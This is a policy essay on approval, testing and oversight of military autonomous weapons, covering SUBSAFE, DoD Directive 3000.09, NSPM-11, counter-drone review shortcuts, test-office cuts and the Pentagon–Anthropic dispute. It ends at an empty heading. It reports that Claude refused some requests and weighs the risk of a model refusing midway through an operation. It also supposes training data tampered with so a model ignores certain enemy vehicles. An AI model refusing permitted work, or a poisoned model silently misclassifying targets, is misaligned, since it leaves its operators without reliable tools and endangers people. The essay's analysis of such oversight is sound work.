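The US Navy has resisted this drift for decades, though it has lapsed at least once. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that this didn't delay the vessel. About 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, that salt water then caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and that ice probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

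Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow purpose of keeping water out of submarines and making sure they can surface if it gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. SUBSAFE certifies design, materials, fabrication and testing for every part that matters to its purpose. The Navy won't certify work, however well done, without what it calls objective quality evidence, such as signed records of welds and pressure tests.

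Three parties have to agree before a submarine goes to sea for trials. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. A technical authority, who sets the engineering requirements, and the submarine safety office, which audits compliance, must both attend and agree. Any of them can stop the process until somebody resolves a problem. The manager therefore can't trade a technical requirement for an earlier launch date. A second review follows the trials before the submarine can operate without restrictions.

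Auditors then keep checking, with one kind of audit for individual submarines and their records and another for the shipyards, contractors and headquarters offices that do the work. Maintenance crews that open a certified system must restore it to its certified condition, and document and sign for their work. Every year, staff watch a video about the Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

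Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. By the time Sullivan testified in 2003, it had lost one more, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine was lost in the programme's first 50 years. At the earlier average rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years to 2003, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. SUBSAFE may not account for all of it, because submarine design and operations also changed. Scharre notes, however, that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones.

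In the mid-1980s, after several breakdowns in certified parts, a senior review group found that the programme suffered from what Sullivan described as "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had already made its safety office independent in 1985, and the reviewers concluded that such offices needed real authority and freedom from outside pressure.

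An organisation can also achieve this without a separate safety office. NASA (2003) studied Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion organisation, which had built safety so thoroughly into everybody's job that it considered such an office unnecessary. It also expected managers to seek out objections when nobody raised any. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors both depended on trained people, and Sullivan warned Congress that staff cuts threatened his command's ability to oversee submarine construction. The Pentagon's more recent cuts to its test offices raise the same worry for AI.

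### Software that changes every month

The Navy has extended SUBSAFE beyond pipes and welds to submarines with computerised steering. But SUBSAFE relies on conditions that a frequently retrained classifier doesn't meet.

| What SUBSAFE relies on | A submarine | A classifier retrained every month |
|---|---|---|
| A clear boundary | Engineers can list the parts that prevent flooding | Retraining can change any of the classifier's answers |
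| Accepted evidence | An inspector can test a joint against a standard | Nobody has an agreed inspection that shows a network is sound |
| Limited rework | Crews recertify the part they opened | Testers may have to repeat the whole set of trials |
| A stable hazard | Water pressure follows known laws | An enemy looks for new ways to fool the classifier |
| Separate faults | A bad joint can sink one submarine | Every drone with the same update has the same fault |

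Suppliers are another difficulty. NASA attributed stability at Naval Reactors to long relationships with three main contractors and relatively few critical suppliers. A defence ministry that builds on a commercial AI model may instead depend on a company that changes the model for civilian customers.

The organisational side of SUBSAFE transfers more easily. A ministry can keep signed records of every software version, let a technical authority block an update, and train staff on past accidents. It can also copy the programme's narrow focus by limiting certification to conventional safeguards, such as the code that keeps a drone inside its area and the link that lets a supervisor abort an attack. The classifier would still need new trials after each retraining, so the army would have to either update it less often or deploy versions that nobody has fully tested.

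## National approval rules before a system is fielded

SUBSAFE requires three parties to agree before a submarine goes to sea. Similarly, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. These reviews are in addition to the hazard process described earlier.

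### Which weapons need senior review

The drone from the earlier examples patrols an area and dives at any vehicle its classifier identifies as an enemy troop carrier. A weapon is semi-autonomous, and exempt from senior review, if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The drone's operator has selected only a type of vehicle, so the drone is autonomous and needs both reviews.

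The definition of a group is unclear in some cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

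The directive exempts four kinds of weapon.

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | It has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon | A guided missile fired at a chosen ship |
| Defence of staffed bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft | An operator can intervene, the targets are materiel, and the attack is sudden or massed | The Phalanx gun |
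| Defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations | An operator can intervene, and the targets are materiel | A gun that protects a robot boat |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic | The targets are materiel | A jammer that disables drones |

The defensive exemptions cover the kind of weapon that caused the best-documented accidents. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably be exempt. Limiting the exemptions to "materiel" targets does little to protect aircrews, since in military usage the term includes aircraft with people in them. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review, but the three officials don't check the results.

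The first exemption depends on the weapon's intended use rather than its capabilities. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive has described an operator making the final decision to attack. A drone fielded with an operator in that role could avoid senior review even if only a setting or a standing order kept it from choosing targets. Under the directive, regional commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. Enforcing this requires reliable records of which mode each weapon was in.

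### Two reviews and a waiver

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Formal development starts after the preliminary design review or, for the largest programmes, at an equivalent milestone. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means operational use, however the department bought the weapon, so a prototype needs this approval if it is sent to war but not if it is used only in trials or exercises.

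| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, interface, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Time and place | The weapon is designed to finish its attack within limits that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask | Trials cover performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
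| Harm to others | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets | Training enables operators to use it with care and within the law of war |
| Failure | The design minimises its probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and monitoring can detect changes in environment, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
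| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

All three officials must approve, so any one of them can stop the weapon, but none heads an independent safety office. The director of operational test and evaluation, who judges whether trials were realistic, doesn't sign the approval but has a representative on the working group that advises the three officials. That makes the arrangement weaker than SUBSAFE, in which the safety office itself can stop a submarine from sailing.

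The directive also doesn't set a pass mark. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". One set of officials might require that the drone mistake fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target, while their successors might approve it without a figure. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' complaint about missing metrics is therefore fair, but fixing the problem doesn't require a new directive, because the existing one already makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

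The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive defines neither urgency nor how long a waiver lasts. Read literally, a waiver removes only the senior review, and the duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. But the senior review is the point at which someone outside the programme has to look at all the evidence together. A 2025 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver.

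### Human judgment is not a human in the loop

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who selects each target, though many people believe it does. The senior reviews exist for weapons whose operators do not select each target.

The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who checks a stretch of front for civilian traffic, then sends a drone there for 20 minutes, could meet that standard without ever seeing the vehicles it hits.

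A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026 by telling NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon denying such a deployment.

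Practice offers less protection than a rule because the department can change it without amending the directive, and it is already considering such a change. The military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and now anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes the document, which Bloomberg News reviewed. The military also warns in the doctrine that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for ethical guidelines that the doctrine doesn't include.

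American officials chose the word "appropriate" for its flexibility. A 2018 government white paper argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. This is reasonable, because the crew of a ship under missile attack can't deliberate as long as staff planning a strike on a depot. But with no fixed minimum, nobody can show that a weapon fails to meet the standard. Reviewers could reduce this problem by writing the required level of judgment into each approval. For the drone, they might require a commander to choose the area, see surveillance less than an hour old and keep a working abort link, all of which an inspector could check.

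### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from caution to speed. The memorandum kept earlier language on human accountability but dropped a requirement for several layers of review before deployment. It also set terms for AI suppliers.

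The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive was public by mid-November, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version. The department may have missed its deadline, or it may have signed a text without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Predictions about the update's content are therefore guesses. Small Wars Journal suggested that it might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk weapons while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones, but the directive does not require a human in the loop. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that the department would change policy before thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He also told NOTUS that his version was drafted to adapt to new technology.

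Reviewing the policy every year makes sense because, as Senator Mike Rounds complained, AI can make a policy outdated in six months. It also creates a yearly opportunity to weaken the rules. The policy could be revised up to three times while a weapon that takes three years to develop is in progress, so the weapon's first and second reviews could apply different rules. Unless each revision specifies how it applies to existing approvals, programme managers could argue for whichever version has the weaker requirements.

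### Is targeting software a weapon?

The revision could also settle whether the directive covers software that chooses targets for other weapons. If only the drone counts as a weapon, the program that chooses its targets is not subject to the directive's reviews. CSIS wants the directive to cover such software and cites NSPM-11, which requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, not just the munitions they direct. Just Security prefers updating the directive to overhauling it, but also finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

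Even if software were classed as a weapon, a targeting aid whose proposals an officer approves would still be exempt from senior review. The directive treats cueing and prioritising targets as semi-autonomous functions, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The classification would add requirements to test the aid under realistic conditions, give operators an understandable interface and review its legality. Software that assigned drones to targets by itself would need the full senior review.

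Software is difficult to classify when an officer approves everything it recommends, because it is then semi-autonomous in name only. If testers planted 100 wrong recommendations and officers approved 90 of them, the department would have good grounds to treat the software as autonomous.

A broad definition may be impractical. CSIS would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include a program that routes ammunition. Command software also changes constantly, and three of the Pentagon's busiest officials can't examine every release. They would either delay releases or approve them without proper scrutiny. A narrower rule could cover the functions that select targets or assign weapons to them, and require a new review when those functions change. This rule would exclude the ammunition program only if engineers could show that it doesn't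 influence target selection.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

A legal weapons review traditionally assesses a finished weapon. The directive requires a legal review when the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, but doesn't define how large a modification has to be. A weapon also needs a new senior review when changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures make it "substantially differ" from the approved version. The legal review must be complete before the senior review, so these changes also require another legal review.

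| What happens to the drone | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Engineers correct an error in its flight log | Tests to confirm that critical safety features still work |
| Engineers retrain its classifier on winter images | New tests and a legal review of the modification; senior review if the difference is substantial |
| The army adds supply trucks to its targets | New legal and senior reviews |
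| The army moves it from open desert to a town | Probably new legal and senior reviews, even if the software is unchanged |
| The enemy adopts new decoys | New tests, and perhaps new reviews |

The armed service that owns the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review. It can ask the working group whether a change is substantial, but the directive doesn't require it to. A programme that wants to avoid delay is therefore the first to judge whether its own update is substantial. A more reliable rule would treat every retrained classifier as substantially different until tests show otherwise.

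The testing rules were also written with more conventional software in mind. They call for tests of each new "operating state", and possibly of the whole system if the transitions between states change. The drone might have states for searching, tracking and diving. Retraining could change which vehicles make it dive without changing those states or the transitions between them. A team that follows the general duty to test any change should catch this, but a team that looks only for new states would miss it.

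A lawyer judging whether commanders can direct the drone at a military objective needs to know what it attacks by mistake, how often, and out of how many civilian objects. Engineers should break the errors down by type of object and by terrain, weather and traffic, and explain how far the blast reaches. They should also explain what the drone does when it loses navigation or meets something unfamiliar, and how its user will know that conditions are outside the range tested.

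An unchanged average error rate isn't enough to approve an update. Suppose a drone's old and new classifiers each make 10 errors on the same 10,000 civilian vehicles, 100 of which are ambulances. None of the old classifier's errors are on ambulances, but all of the new one's are. The overall error rate is still one in 1,000, but the drone now mistakes one ambulance in 10 for a target. Medical vehicles have special protection in war, so a lawyer who saw only the average would miss the most important change.

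The lawyer must also know which version of the system the evidence describes. The records required by the Pentagon's September 2026 software rules should help. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that these records go into an evidence package, much like a list of the software's components.

One way to manage frequent updates is to freeze the reviewed version and review each new version before fielding it. Another is for the lawyer to approve a range of updates in advance, on condition that each passes fixed tests, including a limit for every protected category. The second method is faster but works only for foreseen changes. Neither method suits a drone that keeps learning after launch, because nobody has tested the version that attacks.

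The directive itself creates pressure for updates by requiring tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data to correct unintended behaviour. This is a useful safety feature, but each correction is also a modification. If engineers repair a fault quickly but the review is slow, commanders must choose between using the weapon with a known fault and using a fix that has not been reviewed.

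### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum meant to shorten that wait for equipment that detects, jams or shoots down drones, whether or not it uses AI. Many of these weapons are already exempt from senior review because they are supervised, defensive and aimed at materiel, so the memo speeds up the safety and legal reviews that remain.

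The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the official announcement, sets out the main changes:

- The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
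- Officials must use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk.
- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. If an authority doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

Anyone who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, are exempt from extensive legal review. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or change the rules on operational use.

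A corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, told officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the copy also routed completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The copy omitted a sentence about that deputy helping to coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon hadn't explained the changes when Vincent wrote the article.

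There is a good case for the memo. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and a base that waits months for permission to use a tested jammer is exposed in the meantime. A second review of the same equipment for the same use may find nothing new. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force will also collect technical data, hazard assessments and approved safeguards. If it shares bad results as readily as good ones, reviewers could know more than they did when each service worked alone. The 10-day limit is also less severe than it sounds, because it starts only when the lawyer has the necessary information.

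The main objection to the memo is that it makes refusing a system harder than approving one. A refusal needs a signed explanation and goes to an organisation whose job is to get these systems into use. An official who approves a dangerous system must still sign for its remaining risk under the system-safety standard, but may not face the consequences for years. A fairer rule would require the reasons for either decision to be equally prominent, and would record the risk of approving the system alongside the risk of waiting.

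A second weakness is the term "material change". Engineers can usually tell what has changed in a jammer with fixed hardware and software, but any retraining of a learned classifier that distinguishes drones from birds and light aircraft could create new errors. Enemy drones may also change while the defence stays the same, and it isn't clear that this would count as a material change. If an authority asks for new trials, a team running 100 a day has just enough time within the 30-day limit to complete the error-free run required for a limit of one error in 1,000. If the system fails during that run, the team has no time to repair it and start again.

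An incident near El Paso, months before the memo, illustrates how much it matters where a system is used. In February 2026, border officers at Fort Bliss used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon against metallic party balloons that they mistook for drug cartels' drones. The officers hadn't coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport, as The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* recounts. An earlier review might have established that the laser was safe for its crew and accurate on a test range, but neither finding would have covered the risk of misidentifying a target beside a civilian airport.

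The memo partly addresses this by counting a system as a success only if operators have the training, policies and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. It could therefore speed up approvals with little loss of safety if "same use" required the same surroundings and every retrained classifier counted as a new configuration. Interim approvals could also expire automatically unless new evidence supported them. Without such rules, the result depends on how firmly individual reviewers resist pressure to approve.

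### What other governments publish

Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, including decision-support systems that are not classed as weapons, but may not cover a rule-based gun with an autonomous mode. It makes senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry and requires teams to manage risks throughout a system's life. JSP 936 is broader than the American directive, but it does not send every new autonomous weapon to the same three officials. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also carry out legal reviews of weapons.

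| | Bound by Article 36? | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | JSP 936 and a general account of its weapons reviews | Most results for individual weapons |
| NATO | Most members are | Shared principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 | A common approval: members approve their own weapons |
| Israel | No | General statements about legal oversight | A detailed approval procedure for autonomous weapons |
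| Russia | Yes | Diplomatic statements | Who approves a weapon, and on what evidence |
| China | Yes | Diplomatic position papers | Who approves a weapon, and on what evidence |

Little is public about the last three countries' internal rules, and the rules are hard to infer from the weapons these countries use. Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025, and Just Security reports that it can select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS describes Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that apply in the West, but an outsider can't tell whether the V2U passed a secret review, failed one or never had one. Israel's approval rules are similarly unclear from the dispute over Lavender, because the officers' allegations concern how the military used the software, not what evidence it required before approving it.

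## Independent testing, supplier contracts and legislative oversight

The officials who approve an American autonomous weapon all work for the department that wants to use it. Checks from outside the programme can come from a test office that also reports to Congress, from a company that limits how the armed forces may use its product, and from legislators. These checks don't replace the approval process, but each can present the approving officials with evidence or limits that the weapon's developers didn't choose.

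### Why testers shouldn't answer to the programme manager

A programme manager has to deliver a weapon on time and within budget. A failed trial makes that harder, and the manager has the most say over how demanding the trials are. The manager can make them easier without falsifying anything. For the drone in the earlier examples, the manager could use a range with few civilian vehicles, leave out the jamming, or cancel the winter flights when money runs short. The results would be accurate but would be a poor guide to how the drone would perform in combat.

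Congress created an independent director of operational test and evaluation in 1983. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, and the Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The director reports directly to both the secretary of defense and Congress, so legislators can learn of a bad result even if the service buying the weapon doesn't want them to.

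The director's office mostly oversees trials run by the armed services' own test organisations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Its action officers follow particular weapons through operational testing, in which troops use them in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines the damage a weapon inflicts and withstands. The director also reports to Congress every year, and must provide an unclassified version if the main report is classified.

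### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's independent test office. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the rapid deployment of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

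Reducing the Pentagon testing office's civilian staff to 30 was a cut of between 63% and 76%, depending on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians (a 63% cut). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later counted 126 authorised civilian posts (a 76% cut), according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But the breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 (a 66% cut). The number of authorised posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026.

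The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of those removed had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, but the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The workload per post still rose. By the highest staffing figure, the office had about two programmes for each civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and nearly four once it had 45 posts. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrative staff.

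Two of the losses matter particularly for AI. The office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and action officers told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. An overseer who doesn't understand jamming or spoofing may not notice that a test plan omits them. The office also lost deputy directors who ranked roughly level with two-star generals. Their replacements are more junior, so it is harder for them to tell a general that a trial was too easy.

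GAO reported that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Action officers warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their warning deserves some caution, because they work for the office that lost the posts and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. But GAO reviewed the first year after the cuts, too early for many such faults to have come to light.

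Hegseth defended his wider approach in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A ministry can reasonably make that trade if it knows how much risk it is accepting, but it relies on the test office to find out. By May 2026 the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected its testing. A law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its work. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

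By the end of July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. A Pentagon official said this was because adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because details that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined. But some of the reports had been online for years, so adversaries have had time to copy them. Withholding new reports could protect newer secrets, but it would also leave voters and outside engineers with less evidence about whether weapons work.

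### Who tests autonomous weapons now

The National Law Review identifies two bodies to watch on uncrewed systems. The Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems handles technology development and developmental testing, in which engineers check a design as they build it. Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare handles operational testing as well as training and deployment. The test director can provide an outside check on programmes on the oversight list.

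In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests required by law. GAO therefore asked whether Congress should explicitly include these programmes in the office's duties.

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who does the testing. He announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces. Section 917 of the Senate's draft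 defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a similar robotics command with its own budget line and operational test authority.

Such a command would be well placed to test its own drones, because its units would know how enemies jam and deceive drones and could repeat trials after each monthly software update without waiting for another organisation. But a command set up to field drones quickly would have a reason to pass them. The armed services already have this conflict of interest when they test their own weapons, which is why Congress wanted someone outside them to judge whether the tests were adequate.

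Another part of the Senate draft would make the test director responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. This would be compatible with section 917 if the command ran the trials and the director approved the plans, saw the raw data and reported disagreements to Congress. The director's office would need more staff to do this. The Pentagon may not wait for the bill. The project's leaders wrote in November that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation, so the command could start work before Congress has decided who checks its tests.

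### The contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies that sell AI models usually set conditions on their use. These conditions can work much like regulations if the customer needs the model and can't easily replace it. The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests, so the limit takes effect before anyone is harmed and without a court order.

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later disagreed over the terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so the weapons exclusion was stricter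 than any rule the Pentagon was under.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the terms would also have affected decision-support systems and other defence companies' engineering work, which is much more than the two exclusions Anthropic describes.

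Anthropic refused to drop its limits in February 2026, and Hegseth publicly declared the company a supply chain risk. He signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The label, which the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries, barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

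In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws. She found that the designation violated the company's freedom of speech and was "based on a desire to make a public example" of it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers from contracts and subcontracts.

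The law firms Steptoe and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain the appeals court's reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), respectively.

| Question | The Pentagon's position | Anthropic's position | The majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | No, a model that stops cooperating in an operation could cost lives whatever the motive | Yes, Congress wrote the law with hostile actors in mind | No, a reasonable fear that the model could be unreliable is enough |
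| Could Anthropic influence the model? | Yes, the company could manipulate its software | The Pentagon gave up its claim that the company could alter the government version after deployment | Yes, the company trained the model and could in theory push updates |
| Was there evidence of a problem? | Claude refused some requests, and Anthropic said a possible operation would break its terms | The company had since fixed the refusals | Yes, the refusals and the objection supported the Pentagon's concern |
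| Was it punishment for speech? | No, it was a security measure | Yes, for speaking publicly about AI safety | No |

The two rulings conflict less than the results suggest. The appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive towards the Pentagon, but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the company. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the review that the law requires, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic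 Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. They also feared that other developers would avoid safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked.

The rehearing request was still pending on 18 November, when the government asked the court to refuse it, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

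The Pentagon has a legitimate concern about reliability, since a commander can't plan an operation around software that may refuse halfway through. This justifies objecting to unpredictable refusals, but not to every limit. Armies already plan around a missile's maximum range because they know it in advance. Testers could measure how often a model refuses lawful military tasks, just as they measure how often a classifier mistakes a truck for a troop carrier.

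The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and it remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with an urgent need to remove the company's products. But it could also mean that the Pentagon depended on a supplier it didn't trust, which would make its concern about interruptions more serious.

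### What the presidential memorandum demands of suppliers

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, is meant to prevent a repeat of this dispute through contract terms. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that agencies must use clauses ensuring that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can do so for breach of contract or simply for the government's convenience.

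The ban on modification could improve safety by preventing a supplier from silently replacing the version a ministry tested. The ministry could keep its own copy and install each update only after approving it.

The same clause could be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a supplier discovers that someone has tampered with the model's training data to make it ignore one type of enemy vehicle. Read literally, the clause denies the supplier both permission and the ability to switch the model off. The ministry would need its own shutdown procedure, a way for the supplier to raise the alarm, and staff on duty who could respond.

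The clause is less clear about refusals that the supplier trained into a model before delivery. These could "prevent use" of the system for some tasks, but the supplier would not be interfering with it afterwards. A sensible contract would list the tasks the model must perform and the acceptable refusal rate.

The memorandum also requires agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop standard methods for testing and evaluation. A separate 90-day plan for computing resources was to include a dedicated AI test range. Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed these measures.

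Standard methods would address part of Simmons-Edler and colleagues' complaint that military AI lacks metrics. But the White House reviews the methods before publication, and the memorandum calls for publishing them only "where appropriate". If the methods stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether they would catch a fault. Even with good methods, a programme manager could still get a misleading result by choosing easy conditions, and the office that would normally object has lost most of its staff.

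### Should a company be able to limit a government?

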